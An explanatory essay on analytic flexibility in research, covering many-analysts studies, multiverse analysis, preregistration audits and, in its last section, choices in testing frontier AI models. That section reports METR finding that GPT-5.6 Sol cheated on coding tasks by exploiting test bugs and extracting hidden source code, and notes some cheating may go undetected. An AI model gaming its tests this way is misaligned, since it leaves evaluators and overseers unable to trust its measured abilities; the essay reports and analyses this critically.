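In 2020 Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, each team had to answer nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether a particular brain region was significantly active in relation to some feature of the decision. Raw scans need a lot of cleaning before analysis, and *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports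 that no two teams cleaned them in the same way, which affected both their results and their conclusions.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, tried to find out why teams disagree. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test a well-known claim in social science, that immigration reduces public support for policies such as pensions and health care. The data came from an international survey with six questions about what governments should provide, asked in 31 countries in up to five years between 1985 and 2016. The organisers added the share of immigrants in the population and the yearly change in that share.

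They also removed the usual reasons for wanting a striking result. Every researcher who finished became a co-author, whatever their team found, and each team submitted its analysis plan before running its models.

The teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little over half did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew a separate conclusion for each measure of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with these data in 12. The teams could change their analyses after seeing everyone else's results, but none did.

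Breznau and colleagues then went through every model and listed 166 decisions, such as which countries to include and how to code the survey answers. They tried to predict the estimates from the 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, the researchers' expertise and their views on immigration. About 95% of the variation remained unexplained.

The decisions did matter, because the same decisions applied to the same data would have given the same numbers. The effect of one decision probably depends on the others, so no short list of choices predicts the answer. Breznau and colleagues also left 59 decisions out of their prediction because only one or two teams had made them. With only 71 teams reporting numbers, they could not have estimated the effects of many combinations anyway.

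### One hundred published studies

The organisers of each of these projects picked the question, and may have picked ones on which experts were already likely to disagree. Aczel and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing a random sample of 100 studies, balanced across fields, from articles that social and behavioural science journals had published between 2009 and 2018. They took one claim from each study, always one that rested on a statistically significant result, and gave the claim, the data and the original article to at least five analysts. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

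Each analyst had two tasks. The first was to analyse the data in any way they liked and say whether it supported the claim. The second was to produce a single estimate to compare with the one in the article. For the second task, the organisers sometimes specified which people to exclude or which measure to use, but never the statistical model.

The studies measured outcomes as different as test scores and votes, so Aczel and colleagues converted the estimates into a common unit, Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. If an antidepressant beats a placebo by 2 points on a questionnaire, and the standard deviation of patients' scores is 8 points, then d is 0.25.

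Aczel and colleagues decided in advance to call two estimates the same if they were within 0.05 of each other. In the antidepressant example, an analyst would have to find a benefit between 1.6 and 2.4 points to match the original estimate.

| What counts as agreeing with the original | Share of reanalyses that agreed | Share of studies in which every reanalysis agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate within 0.05 | 34% | 5% |
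| Estimate within 0.20 | 57% | 23% |
| Same conclusion about the claim | 74% | 34% |

The table gives 34% for two different results, the share of estimates that were close to the original estimate and the share of claims that were supported by every analyst who tested them. Most of the reanalyses that did not reach the original conclusion found no effect or were inconclusive (24% of all reanalyses). Only 2% of all reanalyses found an effect in the opposite direction.

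The wider band allows large differences. In the antidepressant example it runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points, so a nearly useless drug and one almost twice as good as the original estimate would count as the same result. Even so, 43% of the estimates fell outside the wider band. The narrow band is strict when effects are large, but the share of robust studies barely changed when Aczel and colleagues instead tried tolerances from 5% to 20% of the original effect.

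The conclusions were more stable than the estimates. For 80% of the claims, more than half of the analysts agreed with the original conclusion. If every analyst had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original conclusion on every claim, all five would agree with it for only 22% of claims (0.74⁵). The actual share was 34%, so the disagreement was concentrated in some of the studies. A reader of a single article can't tell whether it is one of them.

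Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments held up with every analyst, but less than a third of those from observational studies did. This makes sense because random assignment spares analysts many decisions about covariates. It also fits the low level of p-hacking that Brodeur and colleagues found in economists' randomised trials. Large samples gave no protection, since they reduce sampling error but don't determine which analysis to run.

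Aczel and colleagues call their study exploratory, and gaps in the sample could bias its results in either direction. The sample excluded studies whose data were unavailable or whose original numbers could not be reproduced, which probably makes published research look more robust than it is. The analysts had read the original article, which may have drawn them towards its methods, though some may have wanted to find something new. Five analysts are also too few to show the full range of answers that a dataset allows.

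### Running every version at once

Recruiting hundreds of analysts is expensive. Aczel and colleagues paid $100 for most reanalyses and judged that 500 analysts was the most they could manage. A multiverse analysis, which Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel proposed in 2016, needs only one team, which runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports the whole spread of results. Researchers have since tried it on experiments with AI agents.

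Suppose the team running the imaginary antidepressant trial can't settle three choices:

- **Whom to exclude:** nobody, patients who took less than 80% of their pills, or patients who left before week 8.
- **How to code the outcome:** the total questionnaire score, or the mood questions only.
- **Which model to use:** a simple comparison of the two groups' averages, or a regression that adjusts for each patient's starting score.

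Three exclusion rules, two codings and two models make 12 analyses (3 × 2 × 2). The team runs them all and might get these invented results, with effects in Cohen's d.

| Excluded patients | Outcome | Simple comparison | Adjusted for starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Total score | 0.24 (p = 0.09) | 0.25 (p = 0.04) |
| Took too few pills | Total score | 0.28 (p = 0.06) | 0.29 (p = 0.02) |
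| Left early | Total score | 0.33 (p = 0.03) | 0.32 (p = 0.02) |
| Nobody | Mood questions | 0.18 (p = 0.20) | 0.20 (p = 0.10) |
| Took too few pills | Mood questions | 0.21 (p = 0.15) | 0.22 (p = 0.08) |
| Left early | Mood questions | 0.26 (p = 0.09) | 0.25 (p = 0.06) |

Four of the twelve results are significant. An ordinary article would report one of the twelve, perhaps with a second as a check.

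A specification curve is a graph of the same results. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-positive psychology*, published the method in 2020. To draw the curve, the team sorts the estimates from smallest to largest, here from 0.18 to 0.33, and plots them in a row. Below each estimate it marks the exclusion rule, coding and model that produced it, so a reader can see which choices affect the estimates. Here the four smallest estimates all use the mood questions and the four largest all use the total score. Adjusting for the starting score hardly changes the effect size, but it lowers most p-values because it makes the estimates more precise.

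The graph also shows that the estimate grows as the team excludes more patients. This is a concern because such exclusions can undo the randomisation, so the most trustworthy result is in one of the two rows with no exclusions.

All 12 analyses use the same patients, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence, and "4 out of 12" shouldn't be read as a score. To test the whole set, the team can shuffle the labels "drug" and "placebo" among the patients, rerun all 12 analyses, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. Shuffled labels can't have any real effect, so the repetitions show what luck alone would produce. If the median of the 12 estimates from shuffled data is rarely as large as the real median of 0.25, luck is a poor explanation for the curve as a whole.

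A multiverse analysis has two weaknesses. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that it treats every version as correct, so a bad option counts for as much as a good one. It also includes only the options that one team thought of. Breznau and colleagues simulated a multiverse of 2,304 models for their immigration question, and 23 decisions explained about 16% of the variation in its results. With the real teams, they could explain less than 5%, so real analysts evidently differ in ways that a list of options misses. Using many analysts gives a better picture of how researchers behave, while a multiverse takes fewer resources and shows more clearly which choice changed the result. A multiverse also works when the team can't share confidential data.

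### Were the teams answering the same question?

Critics of many-analysts studies argue that the teams only seem to disagree, because they were answering different questions. Analysts who read "Do dark-skinned players get more red cards?" as a question about the difference in rates should adjust for nothing. Those who read it as a question about whether referees discriminate should adjust for things like a player's position, since defenders may commit more fouls. Both readings are sensible, but they have different right answers. In the regulators' terms, the organisers had not stated an estimand.

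Some disagreement in the red-card project clearly came from ambiguity in the research question. Some teams took the question literally, most looked for discrimination, and a few deliberately used unorthodox methods to widen the range of findings. Across hundreds of versions of the analysis that all test for discrimination, the estimates vary much less than the teams' did.

*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) makes a similar criticism of the immigration study. The teams used two measures of immigration and six survey questions, ranging from jobs to pensions, so they were testing several hypotheses at once. Engzell thinks it would have been remarkable if the results had not varied. Much of the variation was also within teams, among estimates that a normal article would have reported. An earlier study of the question, which the teams had reproduced as a warm-up,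 contained 174 estimates that were just as mixed.

In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that researchers should specify hypotheses more carefully. But they say they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They were not looking for the best test of the hypothesis.

Their answer is stronger for judging published research, because ordinary articles are vague too. None of the medical trials that Cro and colleagues examined stated its full estimand, and medicine has stricter rules than sociology. If a vague question allows several answers, an article that reports only one of them misleads its readers, whether or not the differences count as disagreement. Engzell's criticism is still useful because researchers can fix vague questions, and a precise question removes some of the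 variation before anybody opens the data.

Specifying the analysis more closely won't remove all the variation between analysts' results. In Aczel and colleagues' second task, the analysts had the article, a single claim and often instructions about exclusions and measures, but two-thirds of their estimates still fell outside the narrow band.

### Were some of the analyses just bad?

Another explanation for the disagreement is that some analysts were incompetent. The red-card project accepted everyone from undergraduates to full professors. In the immigration study, the organisers found coding mistakes and found that some teams had not run the models they intended, and some conclusions changed as a result.

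Breznau and colleagues did not find that experts agreed with each other more than novices did, as they should if incompetence were the main cause of the disagreement. Neither methodological skill nor beliefs about immigration predicted the results. Aczel and colleagues found no such pattern either, and analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original estimates. When other researchers judged the quality of some of the reanalyses, conclusions were slightly more robust among reanalyses rated medium than among those rated high.

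This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of Aczel and colleagues' analysts rated their own expertise highly, leaving few self-described novices for comparison. The evaluators also judged descriptions and results, not code, so they could have missed programming errors. Expertise may matter more in technical fields. The title of *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* states its finding about a method that measures brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. In *One data set, many analysts*, Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) attribute part of the variation in many-analysts studies to three pitfalls that analysts could avoid. Better analysts would therefore probably narrow the range of answers in some fields, but nothing in the large studies suggests that they would eliminate the differences.

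### Does a split verdict hide similar estimates?

Counting significant results can exaggerate how much analysts disagree, because p = 0.04 and p = 0.06 are almost the same evidence but are counted differently. In the imaginary multiverse, four analysts would announce that the drug works and eight would say they had found no significant effect, although every estimate lies between 0.18 and 0.33.

The objection holds for much of the red-card study. Most teams' estimates were close to the median, and the split of 20 to 9 came partly from differences in how precise the teams thought their estimates were. Engzell says the same of the immigration study, where most estimates lay in a narrow range around zero. In a large survey a tiny effect can be statistically significant, so two teams could report "significant" effects in opposite directions, both too small to matter.

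But the objection does not explain Aczel and colleagues' results, because they compared the estimates themselves and found the reverse pattern, with analysts agreeing on conclusions more often than on the size of effects. The 74% is somewhat reassuring for someone who only needs to know whether an effect exists, but the 34% matters more for someone who has to weigh the size of a benefit against a cost.

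### What a fixed plan can't show

Aczel and colleagues' reanalyses tended to find smaller effects than the original articles, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43, and their results were widely scattered. An analysis plan would help with only one of these differences.

The smaller effects could mean that the original researchers favored analyses that gave bigger results, or that the reanalysts favored ones that gave smaller results. The way the studies were chosen would also produce a gap, because every claim had to rest on a significant result. This excluded any study whose researchers had happened to choose an analysis that did not give one. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to shrink or eliminate this gap. They expect it to do little about the scatter, because registering one analysis and following it does not show that it was better than the alternatives.

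The immigration study supports that expectation. Its teams submitted plans before running their models and had no reason to prefer a striking result, yet they reached opposite conclusions. The evidence is limited, because the teams were free to change their plans and the study had no comparison group without plans.

The imaginary trial shows why the two problems are separate. Committing to one of the 12 analyses keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, whereas picking the best of them afterwards raises it. But a team that planned the simple comparison of total scores, with no exclusions, would report p = 0.09, and a team that planned to adjust for the starting score would report p = 0.04. Both teams would have followed their plans, and both p-values would be valid. Readers of either article could not tell that the result depended on a single choice in the plan.

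A team can do both by naming one primary analysis in its plan and listing the alternatives it will also run. The primary analysis would still decide whether the trial had succeeded, since regulators have to give a yes or a no, and the alternatives would show how much the result depended on that choice of analysis. The team should write the list before it sees the data, because otherwise it could skew the multiverse by adding extra versions of whichever analysis gave the result it wanted.

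If the team doesn't know enough to write a sensible list, Aczel and colleagues suggest exploring one part of the data and holding back the rest for the real test. For particularly important findings, they recommend that journals publish short robustness reports, in which independent analysts try other reasonable analyses.

Neither a multiverse analysis nor a crowd of analysts can establish which analysis is correct, but new data sometimes can. Suppose the total score shows a benefit and the mood questions don't. If several more trials show the same pattern, the drug probably improves something other than mood, such as sleep or appetite, and the two codings measure different things. If the total score shows the larger benefit in one trial and the mood questions show it in the next, the difference was probably noise.

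## 2018 to 2026: how closely preregistered plans are followed, and whether they are worth it

When psychologists preregister a study without submitting it as a registered report, they post a dated plan online, and usually nobody checks the finished article against it. Auditors who have checked find that most articles contain at least one undisclosed departure from the plan.

### Plans too vague to break

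In *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), Claesen, Gomes and colleagues checked every article that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Authors earned the badge by declaring that they had posted a plan, and nobody reviewed the plans. The 23 articles came with 38 plans, 11 of which were unusable. For four of these, the auditors couldn't find the final plan or tell which document it was. The other seven lacked basic details, and six of those didn't describe a statistical analysis.

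They compared the other 27 studies with their plans on six points. Two studies followed their plans throughout, and one departed from its plan but disclosed every change. The other 24 (89%) had at least one change that the article did not fully disclose. Three of the six points accounted for most of the changes.

| Part of the plan | Followed | Changed and disclosed | Changed, not fully disclosed |
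|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Whom to exclude | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Some changes were trivial. One team accidentally recruited 81 children instead of 80, and said so. Several authors thought removing duplicate internet addresses from an online survey was too routine to mention. Claesen and colleagues did not measure whether any change affected a result, and they say the changes are not evidence of p-hacking. But choices about exclusions and statistical models can most easily move a p-value across 0.05, as the imaginary multiverse analysis showed.

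The audit was also lenient towards vague plans. If a plan listed possible predictors without specifying the model, any model built from them counted as following the plan, so a team could pass by committing to very little. The 89% is fairly reliable for this sample, since the auditors asked all the authors for corrections and changed only 14 of their 162 judgements. But the sample included only early users of preregistration, all in one journal.

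A larger study suggests that the problem lasted. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) examined 300 preregistered studies, checking whether someone else could run each study from its plan alone and whether the article matched the plan. They found that plans often lacked the necessary detail and that undisclosed changes were frequent, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusions. Plans had not improved over time. In *Preregistration specificity and adherence*, Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues (2024) found that plans for gambling studies did improve between 2017 and 2020. Claesen and colleagues report that 65% of the 20 articles in that project had undisclosed changes, and that in about 40% of the comparisons the documents were too vague to tell.

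Researchers also change their hypotheses. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites an audit of 459 preregistered psychology studies in which 52% left out a planned hypothesis and 57% added a new one. Such changes make selective reporting and HARKing possible, two of the main practices that preregistration is supposed to prevent.

Adherence looks no better in brain research. An audit led by Peter Clayson, described in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Of these, 92 had led to published articles, and only 15 of the 92 followed their plans completely. Because the sample mixes the two formats, it can't show how much journal review of the plans helped. The registry shows that the other 293 studies exist, but they may still be under way, or they may have failed and gone unpublished.

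### What makes a plan bind

*Restriction of researcher degrees of freedom* (Spitzer, Kroeger and Mueller, 2025) compared 103 plans written on a long, detailed template with 52 written on a widely used general one. The detailed template left researchers less freedom, and peer-reviewed plans left less than plans that had not been reviewed. Careful researchers may be more likely to choose a long template or seek review, so the template and the review may not fully explain these differences. Even in this group, 14 of the 19 articles published so far had undeclared changes from the plan.

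Even a specific plan does little to prevent outcome switching if nobody compares it with the article. *The Uptake of Preregistration* reports that in a study of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals, which publish some of their peer reviews, only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration and 10% discussed how it related to the article.

Departing from a plan is sometimes better science than following it. If the data violate an assumption of the planned test, the team should use a different test and explain why. *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, from the Association for Psychological Science, recommends Willroth and Atherton's template for reporting such changes. The number of changes matters less than whether readers can see them and judge the reasons.

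### Do preregistered studies get different results?

If preregistration prevents p-hacking and HARKing, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results and smaller effects. The team behind the 300-study audit tested this by pairing 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 non-preregistered ones that were published in the same year and cited similar literature. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, summarises both the audit and the comparison. The comparison left out registered reports, so it measures what preregistration achieves without a journal's promise to publish.

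| Measure | Preregistered | Others | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% | No (p = 0.96) |
| Average effect size (as a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 | No (p = 0.18) |
| p-values wrong enough to change the conclusion | 0.1% | 0.5% | No (p = 0.67) |
| Sample size based on a power analysis | 55% | 23% | Yes |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 | Yes |
| Average citations | 18.3 | 15.1 | Barely (p = 0.04) |

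Van den Akker and colleagues conclude that preregistration "did not appear to prevent P hacking", but their data can't rule out a useful effect. If 68% is the right figure for ordinary studies, their 99% confidence interval allows a figure between about 55% and 79% for preregistered ones.

The team also counted results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, it looked up the result for each hypothesis in the plan. Ordinary articles have no such list, so it counted every result except checks and tests labelled exploratory. That probably included minor tests whose outcome the authors didn't care about, which would lower the share of positive results in ordinary articles and hide a difference between the groups. Larger samples in the preregistered studies could also hide a difference, because they detect more real effects, but adjusting for sample size didn't change the finding.

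The team had preregistered this comparison but departed from its plan. It analysed 193 pairs instead of 210, and it dropped predictions of "no effect" after realising they made the comparison unfair. The team disclosed both changes and reported that the planned version of the main test gave almost the same answer.

In 2019, Schäfer and Schwarz found that 64% of the preregistered articles in their sample reported a positive main result, compared with 79% of the others. The median effect was 0.16 in preregistered articles and 0.36 in the others. They used the first result that addressed each article's key question, which is where researchers have the most reason to p-hack. But they drew the articles without preregistration at random from across psychology, so the two groups may have studied different things. Their preregistered group also included registered reports, a weakness that Pick, Takola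 and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, find in every study of this kind that reported a benefit. Including registered reports probably doesn't explain the smaller effects, because Schäfer and Schwarz found similar average effects in registered reports (0.18) and other preregistered articles (0.22).

The estimated difference in positive results ranges from 15 points fewer to one point more, and neither study is conclusive. One matched its studies well but counted the two groups differently. The other examined the most important result but did not match its articles by topic.

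Parapsychology again offers a cleaner test. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found that 16% of results were significant in studies entered in a parapsychology registry, compared with 46.6% in unregistered studies from the same period. The lower figure is still about three times what honest tests of a non-existent effect should produce. Researchers also chose whether to register, so the gap may partly reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't.

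### A retracted paper about rigour

In November 2023 Protzko and colleagues published an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* on studies that used large samples, preregistration and open methods. According to the news report quoted in *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, the article said these practices had raised the "replicability" of 16 findings to 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some other analyses. Protzko's coauthors included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration, and a member of Data Colada, a team known for exposing questionable research.

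Bak-Coleman and Devezer replied in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project had originally set out to study whether merely investigating an effect makes it shrink, not replicability. They also found that the team had not preregistered the replicability analyses, although the article said it had. The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the article in September 2024. Its notice cited, among other faults, "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data", which is a fair description of outcome switching.

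The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) reviewed the case for the journal in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. She found that the article used "original discoveries" sometimes for effects from the labs' pilot studies and sometimes for effects from the larger studies that followed. The difference matters because carrying forward only the ideas that worked in pilots raises the later success rate whatever the methods, just as dropping weak drugs after phase II does. The article said the pilots were preregistered too, but Hullman found plans for only a handful. She noted that a reviewer of the original submission had already complained about the missing information on pilots.

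A commenter on Hullman's post linked to a statement in which the authors seemed to contest some of the objections. The journal had left them free to submit a new article. Gelman pointed out in another comment that many published papers have similar faults and that journals would retract "zillions" a month if they applied the same standard. He may be right that this paper received unusual scrutiny, but few of the others were presented as proof that preregistration works.

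The article had no comparison group of studies done without rigorous practices, so it could not have shown that those practices work, and its retraction doesn't show that they fail. The case is mixed evidence about preregistration itself. Critics could prove that the claim was false because the project's files were public, but only outsiders willing to work through them for months did so, after the journal had accepted the article.

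### Does a valid test need a plan?

The best-known defenders of preregistration, including Brian Nosek, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Daniël Lakens, give two main reasons for it. It separates testing a prediction from searching the data for one, and it lets readers judge how hard the researchers tested their claim. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* connects the second reason with the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a false claim would probably fail. A useless drug is much less likely to pass a test on one planned outcome than on the best of five, and readers need a record of the plan to know which test it passed.

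Berna Devezer, one of the critics of the Protzko article, and her colleagues answer that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid inference. It isn't sufficient because a team can plan a bad test. Suppose researchers give a reading course to two of four schools and plan to analyse the 200 pupils as independent. Pupils in the same school resemble each other, so the test will give too many false positives even if the team follows the plan exactly. Preregistration isn't necessary because researchers can explore half of their data, test the resulting idea on the other half, and get a valid p-value without having posted a plan.

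Defenders of preregistration can accept both points but still disagree with critics about whether readers can trust a researcher's account of how the analysis was chosen. As the carvedilol dispute showed, no correction works if nobody knows how many outcomes the researchers might have used. Researchers' memories can't reliably replace a record, since most of the Danish trial researchers who answered Chan and colleagues were wrong about their own trials. The defenders have the better case here for most ordinary studies, where the researchers didn't set aside data for a second test.

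Mark Rubin goes further and argues that readers don't need to know the history of an analysis. In 1,000 trials of useless drugs, about 50 will seem to improve sleep, whether or not the researchers also measured other outcomes such as mood. If an article claims only that its drug improves sleep, he sees no reason to correct for the other tests or to ask when the team chose sleep as the outcome. He thinks readers need a clear reason for the analysis, the data and code, and evidence that the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses.

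His figure of 50 is correct, but it describes teams that would have reported sleep whatever the results. Teams that measure five outcomes and report only the best one will announce false findings far more often, so a reader needs to know which kind of team wrote the article. Open data may reveal the other four outcomes, but only if the team deposited them. Unlike a plan, though, Rubin's remedy would catch a result that depends on one defensible choice made in advance.

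Szollosi and colleagues object that preregistration doesn't improve theory, because writing a prediction down in advance doesn't change whether the theory implies it. Preregistering days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle in the red clothing study would not have given the researchers a good reason to prefer them to days 7 to 14. Gelman agrees that preregistration can't turn bad science into good science, but he thinks it helps indirectly, because researchers have less reason to run sloppy studies if such studies no longer produce impressive results. That works only if the plans constrain what researchers do, and the audits suggest that many don't.

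Preregistration seems to add little time or stress. Pick and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers, including some who had never preregistered, expected it to greatly improve their designs and analysis plans while slightly lengthening projects and adding a little stress. In the matched comparison, journals took about as long to review preregistered studies (258 days) as the others (269 days).

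Two experiments could settle much of the dispute. In the first, reviewers would read articles whose findings other labs had already tried to repeat, without knowing the results of those attempts, and predict which findings held up. Some reviewers would also see the preregistered plan, and others the data, code and alternative analyses. If the second group did as well as the first, Rubin would be right that readers can manage without knowing what was planned. The second experiment would randomly assign teams to preregister or not, as Nosek and colleagues proposed for registered reports, and have independent labs repeat every study. It would show whether preregistering makes findings more reliable. Comparisons of published articles can't show this while researchers choose whether to preregister. Neither experiment would answer Szollosi and colleagues, because a finding can replicate without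 anyone having a good theory of why.

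## 2025 and 2026: choices left open in testing frontier AI models

When a company releases a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, it usually publishes test scores to show how good the model is. Many of the choices behind those scores stay open until shortly before the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on AI tests at Snorkel AI, as saying that the version of the model, the computing time it may use, the harness and the grading are all typically still changing in the final days before launch.

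### From task set to score

Suppose a company wants to know how well its new model repairs software. The test has six parts:

1. **Task set.** The testers choose the problems, perhaps 500 faults in real programs.
2. **Harness.** This is the software around the model during the test, including its prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. It lets the model open files and run code, and it determines how much of its earlier work the model can see.
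3. **Elicitation.** The testers try to get the model to show the most it can do, for example by rewording the instructions or raising the "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model works on a problem before it answers.
4. **Attempts.** They decide how many times the model tries each problem and when to cut it off.
5. **Grader.** A program, a person or another AI model judges whether each attempt succeeded.
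6. **Summary score.** The testers turn hundreds of verdicts into one number.

Each part leaves a choice that the testers can make after seeing scores, and each has a rough counterpart in a drug trial.

| Part | What testers can still change | Counterpart in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Drop problems that look faulty | Excluding patients |
| Harness | Give the model a better memory | Changing how doctors give the drug |
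| Elicitation | Try several settings and report the best | Testing several doses and reporting one |
| Attempts | Run the test again | Adding patients after a failed test |
| Grader | Reclassify doubtful successes | Redefining the outcome |
| Summary score | Report the best run instead of the average | Choosing another summary measure |

E9 lets statisticians adjust their plan until unblinding, but an AI test has no equivalent point because the scores come in as the runs finish. Repeating a test is also far quicker than repeating a trial.

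Testers who want to know what a model can do at its best have to try several settings, because a poor prompt can hide an ability. But the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Testers can avoid this by choosing the settings on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another, just as a second trial can confirm an outcome that looked promising in the first.

A published score may differ from another possible score because the testers tried several versions and published only the best (undisclosed selection), published several versions side by side (disclosed alternatives), or repaired a test that was marking answers incorrectly (correction). A plan fixed in advance mainly protects readers against undisclosed selection.

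### The private versions of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating that adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents.

In April 2025 Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, did very well on LMArena's site, but the version there was not the one Meta had released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When LMArena added the public version, it ranked below several older models. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a post that put it in 32nd place.

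Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the site's rules did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers had no notice that the ranked model differed from the one they could download, as if a drug company had tested one formulation and sold another.

Meta also had many versions to choose from. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million of the site's head-to-head comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the scores they liked. They counted 27 private models that Meta tested in a single month before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high on average.

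Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. LMArena disputed several of their claims, saying that it publishes only the rating of the model a company releases and that it designed this policy to stop companies from reporting their highest test score. Arena, as the site is now called, argued that any selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as fresh votes come in. It also promised to mark a released model's rating as provisional if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the label until the model had 2,000 new votes.

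The statistical part of this defence is sound, because fresh votes work like a second trial and a rating that was high by luck will fall back. But they don't correct for a model tuned to please the site's visitors, and they couldn't help in the Llama case, where the model on the site wasn't the released one. Willison adds that companies can still submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw the weaker ones, which hides useful evidence of how well they are doing. This is publication bias, and new votes for the best model don't reveal the results of the withdrawn ones.

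Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. But Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the team "used different models for different benchmarks", according to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026). If so, no single model produced all of the published results.

A plan enforced by the site would have prevented this undisclosed selection, because Meta would have had to name a version in advance and accept whatever rating it received. LMArena's narrower remedy, a September 2025 policy, admits only generally available models to the leaderboard. This stops companies from advertising the rating of a model nobody can use, but they can still test many versions and release the one that voters like best. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions.

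### What to do with a run that cheats

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had a rule in place before it met its hardest case. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

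In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The result depends on how these runs are counted. In an invented example, four of ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours succeed honestly, four cheat and two fail. The table's middle column shows the success rate in this example, and the right-hand column shows METR's actual estimates for the whole test.

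| Cheating runs count as | Invented example | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 4 of 10, or 40% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Nothing, because METR drops them | 4 of 6, or 67% | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Successes | 8 of 10, or 80% | Over 270 hours |

In the example, the horizon would be below 16 hours under the standard rule and above it under the other two.

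Drug regulators would call cheating an intercurrent event. METR's rule, which counts cheating runs as failures, corresponds to the composite strategy. Counting those runs as successes resembles the treatment-policy strategy. Dropping them resembles comparing only the patients who finished a trial, which ICH warns against. In METR's test, dropping them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

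METR published all three figures and said which one followed its usual method. Without the rule, a tester could have announced either 270 hours or 11.3, depending on how cautious they were. Even so, METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. The rule covers only runs that METR has recognised as cheating, and some cheating may go unnoticed. It also assumes that a model that took a shortcut could not have finished the task honestly. These weaknesses matter little when cheating is rare, but when it is common they can decide the result, much as no method for handling missing data can rescue a trial that has lost half its patients.

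METR relied instead on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend, from which it concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. That judgement is sensible, but it depends partly on numbers from the company that made the model. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

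A fuller plan could have set a limit on cheating above which METR would repair the tasks and run them again. Better instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. For each level, the testers divide the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and square the result. If the human took 10 moves, a model that takes 100 moves scores 1% for that level, and a model that takes 20 moves scores 25%. At launch in March 2026, no leading AI model scored above 0.5% overall.

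In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation excluded special harnesses from its official scores. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. One harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that scores from a specially built harness mostly reflect how much its designers know about the games.

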